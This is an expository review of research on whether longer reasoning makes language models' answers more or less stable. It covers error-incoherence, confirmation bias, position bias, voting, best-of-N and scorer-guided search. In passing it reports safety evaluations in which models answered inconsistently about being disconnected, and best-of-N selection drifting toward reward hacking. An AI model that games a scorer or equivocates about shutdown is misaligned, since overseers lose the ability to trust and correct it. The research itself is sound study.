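Mikaelson and colleagues also found steady choices that did not maximise expected value. They compared realistic scenarios in which models tended to avoid risk. In three of them, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and changing the prompt moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In three others, a bad outcome meant only less of something, such as revenue or trips, and the switching point moved by 0.15 to 0.24. They tentatively suggest that a model is steady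 when the problem leads it to a single rule, whether that rule is to maximise the average or never to cross a threshold. If nothing in the prompt settles which rule applies, the model has to pick one in every response, and a small change in wording can change which one it picks.

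## The case that longer reasoning makes a model's answers less stable

More reasoning could also make a model's answers less consistent, and there are two main ideas about how.

One reason longer reasoning may make answers less stable is that small differences between attempts grow. A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, and every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Two attempts at the same question can therefore drift apart early and stay apart. Suppose each step of a calculation adds an independent random error with standard deviation s. If nothing corrects these errors, the result after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 10s. If each step also removes a tenth of the error so far, the standard deviation never exceeds about 2.3s. If each step instead enlarges the error so far by 5 percent, the standard deviation after 100 steps is more than 400s.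 The outcome of reasoning in words also depends on whether the model corrects its mistakes faster than they spread, although such reasoning isn't a running total.

The other idea is that the model uses its reasoning to justify its first leaning instead of testing it. If that leaning depends on the order of the options, or on the few words that happened to come first, the answer can change when they do. But if the leaning is the same every time, the answers will agree, whether or not they are right.

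### How the *Hot Mess* study measured inconsistency

Most of the debate concerns Hägele and colleagues' experiments, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wanted to know whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. For every question they split a model's error into bias and variance, and then divided the totals:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

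The result is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and 1 if all of its error is variance.

For multiple-choice questions, their main version of the split uses probabilities instead of squared distances. Let f(y) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer y in one attempt. The researchers average the logarithms of the model's probabilities over all attempts and rescale the result so that the options sum to one, which gives an average prediction f̄. Then

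average of −ln f(y) = −ln f̄(y) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f).

The left side is the error. On the right, the first term is the bias and the second is the variance, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a single attempt is from the average prediction.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.1 in the other half. Its error is (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20. The average prediction is 0.5, so the bias is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. That leaves 0.51 for the variance, and error-incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or 42 percent. A model that gave the correct option 0.3 every time would have the same error but an error-incoherence of zero.

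Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model did | What varied between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answered graduate-level science questions | Random sampling and the worked examples in the prompt |
| MMLU | Answered general-knowledge questions | Random sampling and the worked examples in the prompt |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixed 500 problems in real software | Random sampling |
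| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about safety, such as how it would react to being disconnected | Random sampling |
| Synthetic task | Imitated a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface | The starting point |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers trained their own small networks for the synthetic task. They collected at least 30 attempts per question, the number at which their estimates stabilized. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts consisted of three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. Variance on those two tasks therefore reflects failures of both repeat consistency and presentation invariance.

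### Longer questions, longer attempts and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues looked at reasoning length in three ways, and the results don't all point in the same direction.

The researchers first sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and, on the coding tasks, with the number of actions a model took. The trend was noisier on the safety questions, and the detailed results cover only the question sets that showed a noticeable trend. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time it replied.

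Some of the safety questions were open-ended. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. The variation generally grew with reasoning length. This is weaker evidence of unstable judgement, because two answers can differ in wording and detail but contain the same verdict.

The synthetic task comes closest to showing that errors accumulate. Networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict each step the search program would take, then took 2,048 steps in a row, with each prediction determining the next input. The researchers removed random sampling, so the variance came from differences in where runs from different starting points ended up. Error-incoherence rose step by step, though in the smaller networks it levelled off once they lost the correct path and stalled.

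Next, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into shorter and longer halves, measured by length or, for coding, by number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-Bench, although accuracy hardly differed between the halves.

Finally, the researchers changed the amount of reasoning directly, using the low, medium and high settings on OpenAI's models and budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens on Sonnet 4. With more reasoning, accuracy on GPQA rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The drop was much smaller than the difference between short and long attempts.

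Of the three experiments, only the budget experiment changes how much a model reasons while keeping the questions the same. If length by itself made answers unstable, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence, but it mostly lowered it. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so if total error also fell, as the higher accuracy suggests, the variance itself must have fallen.

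Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets give a model more room to backtrack and correct itself. They couldn't check this directly because the companies don't publish how the budget settings work. As a partial test, they counted how many times Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, which often means it is rechecking an earlier step. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count was associated with more error-incoherence.

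### What a share of error can hide

Critics objected that a ratio can rise while a model becomes more consistent. The coding tasks show how. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives

error-incoherence = p.

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it is close to zero for a model that almost always fails. When a model's pass rate improves from 50 to 90 percent, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 90 percent.

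This is a serious problem for comparing strong models with weak ones, but it doesn't explain the results on length. Models made more errors on the questions they reasoned about longest, and the variance on those questions was higher both in absolute terms and relative to the error. Longer attempts at a given question also didn't succeed more often, so a higher success rate couldn't have raised the ratio.

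A better objection is that models reason longer about questions they find hard. Hägele and colleagues themselves use reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty. Length also increases with ambiguity. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared models' reasoning with people's estimates of how likely various conclusions were. The more people disagreed about a conclusion, the longer models tended to reason about it, with a correlation of up to 0.50. A model's answers to such questions might vary however long it reasons.

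The calculation assumes that the answer key contains no mistakes. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that gives the true answer every time appears to have a steady bias. Models make few other errors on easy questions, so a few mistakes in the key could lower error-incoherence where reasoning is short.

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but something other than length may still explain why longer attempts agree less. Perhaps only one answer has a short, plausible argument behind it, while several have long ones. Short attempts would then agree and long attempts would differ, even if length itself had no effect. Or a model might write more when it has difficulty, in which case its uncertainty would cause the length. On GPQA, the worked examples could also affect both the length and the answer.

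### Model size, and a change of name

The study's results are mixed on the question in its title, how failures change as models become more intelligent. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more error-incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. In the synthetic task, bias fell faster than variance as networks got larger, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

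The researchers also included an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The survey measured people's impressions, and its idea of coherence, roughly how well a single goal explains an entity's behaviour, has little to do with how much repeated answers vary.

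In their blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics thought this went well beyond the data. A model that consistently makes the same mistake on a science question usually lacks some knowledge rather than having the wrong goal. A model with low error-incoherence could also still have circular preferences.

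Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had written the blog post hastily and that parts were sloppy. The team revised it to make clear that the measure describes only the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error or how consistent a model's successful attempts are.

The measure's name also changed, apparently with the revision. Early critics called it "incoherence", while the current version of the paper, which cites work from March 2026, uses "error-incoherence". The formula in the blog post still has the old label. The revised post also describes the measure's relationship with model size as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein stood by the relationship with reasoning length, calling it extremely robust.

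The correlation holds up despite the criticism. Answers that follow unusually long reasoning vary more, even among attempts at the same question, so when the reasoning is long, it makes sense to ask again before relying on the answer. But the experiments on language models don't show that the length causes the variation, and the results of the one that deliberately changed the amount of reasoning mostly suggest that more reasoning makes answers more stable.

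### Making a model keep thinking

Several other studies have found that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer, but according to Hägele and colleagues, they generally don't separate steady errors from scattered ones. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) is an exception. When a model had finished reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" so that it would continue, and they did this repeatedly. After each extension they sampled several final answers and calculated their entropy,

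−Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of samples that gave each answer. Entropy is 0 when all the samples agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. It rose with further extensions on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-8K and MATH-500.

Here the researchers controlled the length, so the extra reasoning did cause the extra variation. But Hägele and colleagues note that inserting "Wait" may not reproduce what happens when a model reasons for longer without that prompt. The word also suggests that something is wrong. If nearly every sample already agrees on an easy problem, a prompt to reconsider can do little except create disagreement. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models reached the correct answer in their first solution more than 92 percent of the time, yet used about 40 percent of their text for further solutions.

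This could explain why budgets and inserted words have opposite effects. A budget lets a model keep reasoning while it still has something to work out and stop when it has finished, whereas an inserted word makes it continue after it has stopped.

Switching thinking on or off is a cruder comparison. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 questions designed to be easy for people but to prompt hasty answers from models. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must say whether to walk or sail there.

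| Model | Thinking | Correct answers | Questions right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.3% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 74.0% | 64% |

Thinking made both models slightly more accurate, and both answered slightly more questions correctly on every run. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three. With thinking, GPT-5.4 gave ten more correct answers, but only one more question was answered correctly on every run, which accounts for three of the ten, so most of the gain came on questions it still sometimes got wrong. These differences are too small to establish much.

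### Reasoning that supports the first answer

The other proposed mechanism resembles confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for it in Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, three small models without built-in reasoning.

The researchers first recorded the probability each model gave to every answer when it had to respond immediately. If one answer had most of the probability, they counted this as a strong leaning. They then asked the model to write out its reasoning, and had four more capable models vote on which answer that reasoning supported. This let them test separately whether a leaning shapes the model's reasoning and whether it leads the model to give an answer its reasoning doesn't support.

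They found signs of both. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on everyday commonsense questions, when the model leaned strongly toward an answer, its reasoning was shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The reasoning also supported the model's original answer more often, and it seldom changed whether the answer was correct. When the leaning was weak, answers changed more and depended more on how the model had written its reasoning.

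In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning written by another. They used only cases where the reasoning was complete enough to support an answer and that answer differed from the recipient's first choice. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the recipient accepted the other model's conclusion.

| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong leaning | Medium | Weak |
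|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General commonsense | Mistral | OLMo2 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| General commonsense | OLMo2 | Mistral | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Social situations | Mistral | OLMo2 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Social situations | OLMo2 | Mistral | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

A strong leaning thus outweighed contrary reasoning in about half the cases or more. This resistance can be reasonable, since a well-informed reader should also be slower to give up a well-founded belief. It is a fault when the model is confidently wrong, and reasoning helped Mistral least on those questions.

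A model's initial leaning seems to influence its answer less when the problem requires calculation. On mathematical word problems, reasoning raised the three models' accuracy from 22 to 34 percent, 29 to 48 percent and 24 to 53 percent. On the general commonsense questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 71 to 69 percent. Wan and colleagues argue that problems with formal rules leave less room for confirmation bias than problems that depend on unstated knowledge.

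Their findings are evidence against instability across repeated answers, because a strong leaning should make those answers more alike, including the wrong ones. In the *Hot Mess* study's terms, that would lower error-incoherence by turning variance into bias.

Work on refusals also suggests that answers can settle early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* cut off a model's reasoning at various points and let it continue several times from each. It measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of continuations that ended in a refusal. This is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95 to 5 split would give. Two attempts that end differently have therefore probably diverged near the start rather than later. Some requests are plainly harmful or harmless, though, and a model should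 settle those quickly.

On factual questions, a model's stated confidence in a guess can rise as it reasons. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b considered a few possible answers to one question at a low reasoning setting, then declined to answer. At a higher setting, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". Across questions, more reasoning made wrong final answers appear earlier in the text and recur more often, frequently with invented details. Any answer has more chances to recur in a longer text, so the rising confidence is better evidence of confirmation bias than the repetition.

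### Position bias after written reasoning

If reasoning tends to support a model's first leaning, and the order of the options influences that leaning, reasoning could strengthen position bias. Buchanan and Foster found this pattern when they repeated their portfolio experiment with four small models and told them to explain their reasoning before choosing.

The estimated position effect, α, is the amount that being listed first adds to the log-odds of a model picking an option. If the model would otherwise be equally likely to pick either of two portfolios, it picks the one listed first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−α)). For Llama 3.1, α rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which raises that probability from 54 to 93 percent.

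Reasoning also made the models' choices more decisive overall, which could inflate α even if position mattered no more than before. Buchanan and Foster's estimates include a scale κ, which measures how strongly a model's log-odds respond to the value of a portfolio. Dividing α by κ corrects for the added decisiveness and shows roughly how many percentage points of expected return the first position is worth to the model.

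| Model | α without reasoning | α with reasoning | Worth of first place without reasoning | Worth of first place with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

Even after this correction, the bias grew in the first three models. The effect on Llama 3.1 is very large, given that the portfolios' expected returns ranged only from 2 to 18 percent. Qwen3 switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second, but its estimate is fragile. When the model answered without reasoning, choosing the pairs of portfolios at random instead of by design moved its α from 0.30 to about −0.99.

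Buchanan and Foster also measured how often position decides a choice, using seven open models that answered without reasoning. In 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice. It decided 14 percent of choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42 percent of those in which the model valued the two portfolios about equally. A larger α lets position override larger differences in value.

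Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models may have rationalised their position bias, or that reasoning may have introduced new ways for early steps to determine later ones. Their estimates can't distinguish between these explanations.

Differences in training may explain why this result seems to contradict *AI Revealed Preferences*, in which models that reasoned had less position bias than models that didn't. The reasoning models in that study had been trained with rewards for reasoning that reached good answers. Buchanan and Foster told small models to explain themselves, and three of the four had no built-in reasoning mode. A model that was never trained on the results of its reasoning may give an explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't compare the two portfolios carefully.

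## Whether combining many attempts removes inconsistency

Attempts at the same question can end in different answers, and an obvious remedy is to make many attempts and combine them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual method, majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the attempts. Wang and colleagues expected this to work because sound reasoning should lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning should go wrong in different ways. With 40 attempts per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

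They called the method "self-consistency". *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same term to mean how steadily a model applies a concept across related prompts.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote of 11 attempts is right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If each attempt is instead right with probability 0.4, the majority is wrong about 75 percent of the time with 11 attempts and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

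If a vote is right with probability q, two separate votes agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². That figure is the same for q and 1 − q, so repeat consistency rises equally in both cases:

| Attempts per vote | Right, if each attempt is right 60% of the time | Right, if each attempt is right 40% of the time | Two votes agree, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 63% |
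| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time. A vote over many of its attempts will almost always be right. The guide also says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts, but that can't be true for questions where the most common answer is wrong.

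Voting among many attempts can reduce the chance of a correct answer on most questions in a test. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models without built-in reasoning answer the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, at least 64 times each. A vote among 64 attempts was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on some questions outweighed the losses on others.

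There is little evidence on newer models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) reports that voting across five attempts raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on school mathematics from 78 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78 to 74.3 percent. The test used only 100 problems and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. A score of 74.3 percent is impossible on 100 problems, so some must have gone uncounted.

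### Averaging instead of voting

An agent that reports probabilities can average its attempts instead. Hägele and colleagues tried this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 attempts per question, in each of which the model estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They formed ten separate groups of up to 32 attempts, averaged the probabilities within each group, and compared the ten averages. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of attempts in a group, but the bias didn't change.

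In theory, averaging independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, therefore falls, but the total error can't drop below the bias. If bias and variance each account for half of a single attempt's error, averaging 32 attempts removes 48 percent of the error, and nearly all of what remains is bias.

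Voting changes the bias. We can show this with the earlier two-answer question by scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measuring error as the squared distance from 1. Here, "average" means the agent reports the share of its attempts that gave each answer.

| Method | Each attempt right | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
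| Average of 101 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Vote of 101 | 60% | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One attempt | 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Average of 101 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| Vote of 101 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Averaging many attempts preserves the agent's uncertainty, whereas voting turns a slight preference into near certainty. But an agent that has to act can't always use an average, since there may be no action halfway between two moves. Hägele and colleagues point out that combining attempts is impractical when actions have lasting effects. For example, an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try again.

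### Voting on one presentation of a question

Repeating an identical prompt can't remove a bias that comes from the prompt. Suppose a model has no preference between A and B but picks whichever comes first 60 percent of the time. If it answers once in each order, its two choices agree 48 percent of the time. If it takes the majority of 101 answers in each order, the first option wins about 98 percent of the time, so the two majorities agree only about 4 percent of the time. Voting makes the model's choice much more repeatable when the order stays the same, but also much more dependent on the order.

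Shuffling the options between attempts solves the problem of position bias, because the bias then helps each option equally often. Ding (2026) tested how much the order matters in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of Ding's majority answers from 50 to 29 percent. Some of the agreement between attempts had therefore been on a position in the list rather than an answer.

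### When the wrong answers agree

Voting works best when wrong answers differ, but extended reasoning makes them more alike. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, eight times per problem, on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong attempts at the same problem were more likely to give the same answer with thinking on. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of this rose from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model and from 30 to 49 percent for the larger one.

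Each comparison used the same network, so training can't explain the difference. Position bias can't explain it on MATH-500 either, because those problems aren't multiple choice. One would expect this difference if reasoning tends to build on an early leaning, but the experiment didn't test that mechanism.

This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37 to 14 percent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across the eight models in the study, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of single-attempt errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16 percent of the errors with reasoning and 9 percent without it.

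### Giving some attempts more weight

A vote can also count some attempts more than others, but weighting them by the model's own confidence adds little. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's answers by their length-adjusted probability, accuracy was 74.1 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the plain vote. PaLM had assigned its solutions similar probabilities.

Althoubi tested seven schemes for weighting votes, based on signals such as the probability of the answer and the length of the reasoning. None of the 280 combinations of scheme, model and benchmark was reliably better than a plain vote. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5 percent of the time.

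Bahuguna's results for Qwen suggest one reason. Qwen's confidence was extremely high even in attempts that disagreed with the most common answer. When such an attempt named its option, the probability of that option was typically more than 700 million times that of the next most likely one.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* describes a more promising scheme. Each chain of reasoning is cut off three-quarters of the way through, and the model finishes it again. Answers that reappear get more weight. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. For gpt-oss-120b on olympiad science questions, right answers reappeared 66 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for wrong ones.

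The researchers proved how this changes the arithmetic for a question with two possible answers. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let r and w be the chances that a right and a wrong answer reappear. If an attempt and its restart disagree, they add equal weight to both answers and cancel out. The right answer therefore wins a large vote when p · r > (1 − p) · w, which means

p > w / (r + w).

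At gpt-oss-120b's rates, the model would need to be right only 25 percent of the time, rather than more than half. In practice, plain voting typically needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the best version of the method to reach about the same accuracy. The method helped little where plain voting left little room for improvement.

This method treats one kind of repeat consistency as evidence that an answer is right, so it is less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when wrong answers are stable too. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 62 percent of gpt-oss-120b's wrong answers reappeared. In the extreme case, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a "self-consistent error", the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples, so no weighting of those samples can recover the right answer.

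Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often a wrong majority vote could be corrected by choosing a different answer from the same attempts. They took 16-attempt votes from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 attempts had the right answer in only 43 percent of cases.

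Ma and Zhang then collected eight more attempts and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model changed almost nothing. Programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran did better. When at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Attempts from a more accurate model also corrected many errors, but combining the two models was no better than using the more accurate one alone.

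### How voting can create a cycle

Voting can also make an agent incoherent even when every attempt is coherent. Suppose that on each attempt a model is equally likely to rank three options ABC, BCA or CAB. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A majority vote on each pair, taken over many attempts, therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century.

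If a separate attempt answers each of the three questions, the answers form a cycle a third of the time. If a majority vote among 11 attempts decides each question, this rises to 68 percent, and with 101 attempts it rises to more than 99 percent. The agent can avoid cycles by having its attempts vote on whole rankings, because the winner is then always a ranking that some attempt produced. But the three rankings in this example are equally popular, so the winner would often change from one vote to the next.

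Real models may contain such mixtures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which ruled out a single ranking with random errors, goes on to test a mixture of up to five rankings. Each response first draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then guesses, and otherwise it favours the option with the higher score θ in that ranking. The chance of choosing i over j is therefore

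Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ].

The researchers fitted this formula to the choices of seven open models on four tasks: whom to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, which joke is funnier, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. On the driving dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4 consistently favored sparing children and pregnant women in the dilemmas, but its effective number of rankings for jokes was about three.

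People's answers to the driving dilemmas were also mixed. About 59 percent fitted a ranking like Gemma 4's, and 26 percent fitted one that protected people such as doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, whereas each model's rankings came from a single network.

Questions of fact also produced several rankings. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 put it third in two of its rankings, which together had 41 percent of the weight, and forty-first in the ranking with the most weight. Sets of three cities that included Denver were more than twice as likely as the average set to break the pattern a single ranking would produce.

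In most cases the mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking. Its largest gains were on the driving dilemmas and the half-lives. But the number of rankings is uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable with five, so the estimate of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful. Errors correlated across comparisons could also look like several rankings. Nobody has yet checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

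### Letting a scorer choose

A learned scorer can pick out a right answer that only a few attempts reach and that would lose a vote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the simplest version, best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N responses and the program returns the highest-scoring one. With a perfect scorer and a model that is right 40 percent of the time, the best of 11 is wrong only if all 11 attempts are wrong, which happens 0.4 percent of the time. A vote of 11 on the same question would be wrong 75 percent of the time.

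*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no scorer can do better at best-of-N than one that always ranks the better of two responses higher. Any harm from adding responses must therefore come from the scorer's errors. Suppose a scorer ranks right solutions above wrong ones, except that it gives 1 percent of wrong solutions the highest score of all. Suppose also that there are two possible answers and the model is right 40 percent of the time.

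| Responses | Vote is right | Best-of-N is right | Two best-of-N choices agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| 11 | 25% | 93% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,001 | almost never | 0.2% | more than 99% |

Choosing the response with the highest score works far better than voting when there are only a few responses. As the number of responses grows, the scorer will probably give a bad one the highest score, which is a form of the optimizer's curse. Consistency across repeated runs rises, falls, and then rises again as the agent starts to choose the same wrong answer each time.

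A 2023 experiment showed a similar decline. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), results got worse beyond 16 responses when 25 percent of the labels were noisy, about the share people disagree on in real preference data. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions. It found that choosing from more candidate actions increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

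### Searching with a scorer

A scorer can also guide a search while the model is still reasoning. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a search that keeps several partial solutions at once. At each step, the model writes eight continuations of each partial solution, the scorer rates them all, and the program keeps the best eighth. One type of scorer estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

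Yu and colleagues compared this search with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was right. With one solution per problem, search guided by the step scorer had a solve rate over 20 percentage points higher on the school mathematics problems. It had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions per problem, and with 32 it was about 5 points worse. With the other scorer, on the harder MATH problems, search had already lost its lead at four solutions per problem and was about 20 points worse at 32.

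The second result varied with difficulty. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B, one of the two models in the study.

| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on easier levels | +1.2 | −32.8 |

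Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where guidance would be most useful. In 77 to 89 percent of its failures, the model had generated a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the scorer ranked it too low for the search to keep. Search also generated about eight times as many continuations as it kept, so the comparison understates how much computation it used.

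But repeated sampling's advantage is partly theoretical, because even if one of 32 independent solutions is right, something still has to identify it. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematical proofs, but in most other settings the agent needs a vote or another scorer. Yu and colleagues also used small models and scorers, and didn't test whether larger scorers would make fewer mistakes.

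### Reducing the harm from scorer errors

One remedy is to choose response i with a probability proportional to exp(β · scoreᵢ), instead of always taking the response with the highest score. At β = 0 every response is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches best-of-N. When Yu and colleagues used random selection of this kind, the search was up to 12 percentage points more likely to keep a usable partial solution. The robot study found only a modest benefit, and no single β worked best for both safety and success at the task. Random selection also adds variation between attempts, so it can make choices more accurate but less repeatable.

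Combining several scorers helps too, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it doesn't eliminate the problem. Scorers that make the same mistakes will still agree on a bad response.

A program can also combine scoring with voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer and returning the answer with the highest total. In the example with 101 responses, one wrong solution that the scorer mistakenly rates highly is then weighed against the combined scores of about 40 right ones. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used this method with a scorer that reasons about each step before judging it. Trained on 1,000 examples of checking mathematics, it beat an ordinary scorer trained on about a hundred times as many labels by 8 percent on physics questions and 4.5 percent on programming tasks.

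A scorer's judgements can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Khalifa and colleagues found that, before training, the language models they used as scorers could gain or lose 3 to 4 points out of 100 on finding mistakes when a few words in the instructions changed.

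## Whether the effect depends on having a payoff to calculate

Most of the evidence on combining attempts comes from mathematics and science questions, where it is clear what counts as a right answer. An agent that divides money, judges a quarrel or responds to a threat often has to decide what matters before it can calculate anything. The results on risky choices suggest that reasoning makes evaluations more consistent mostly when the problem determines what to calculate, so it should help less in these cases.

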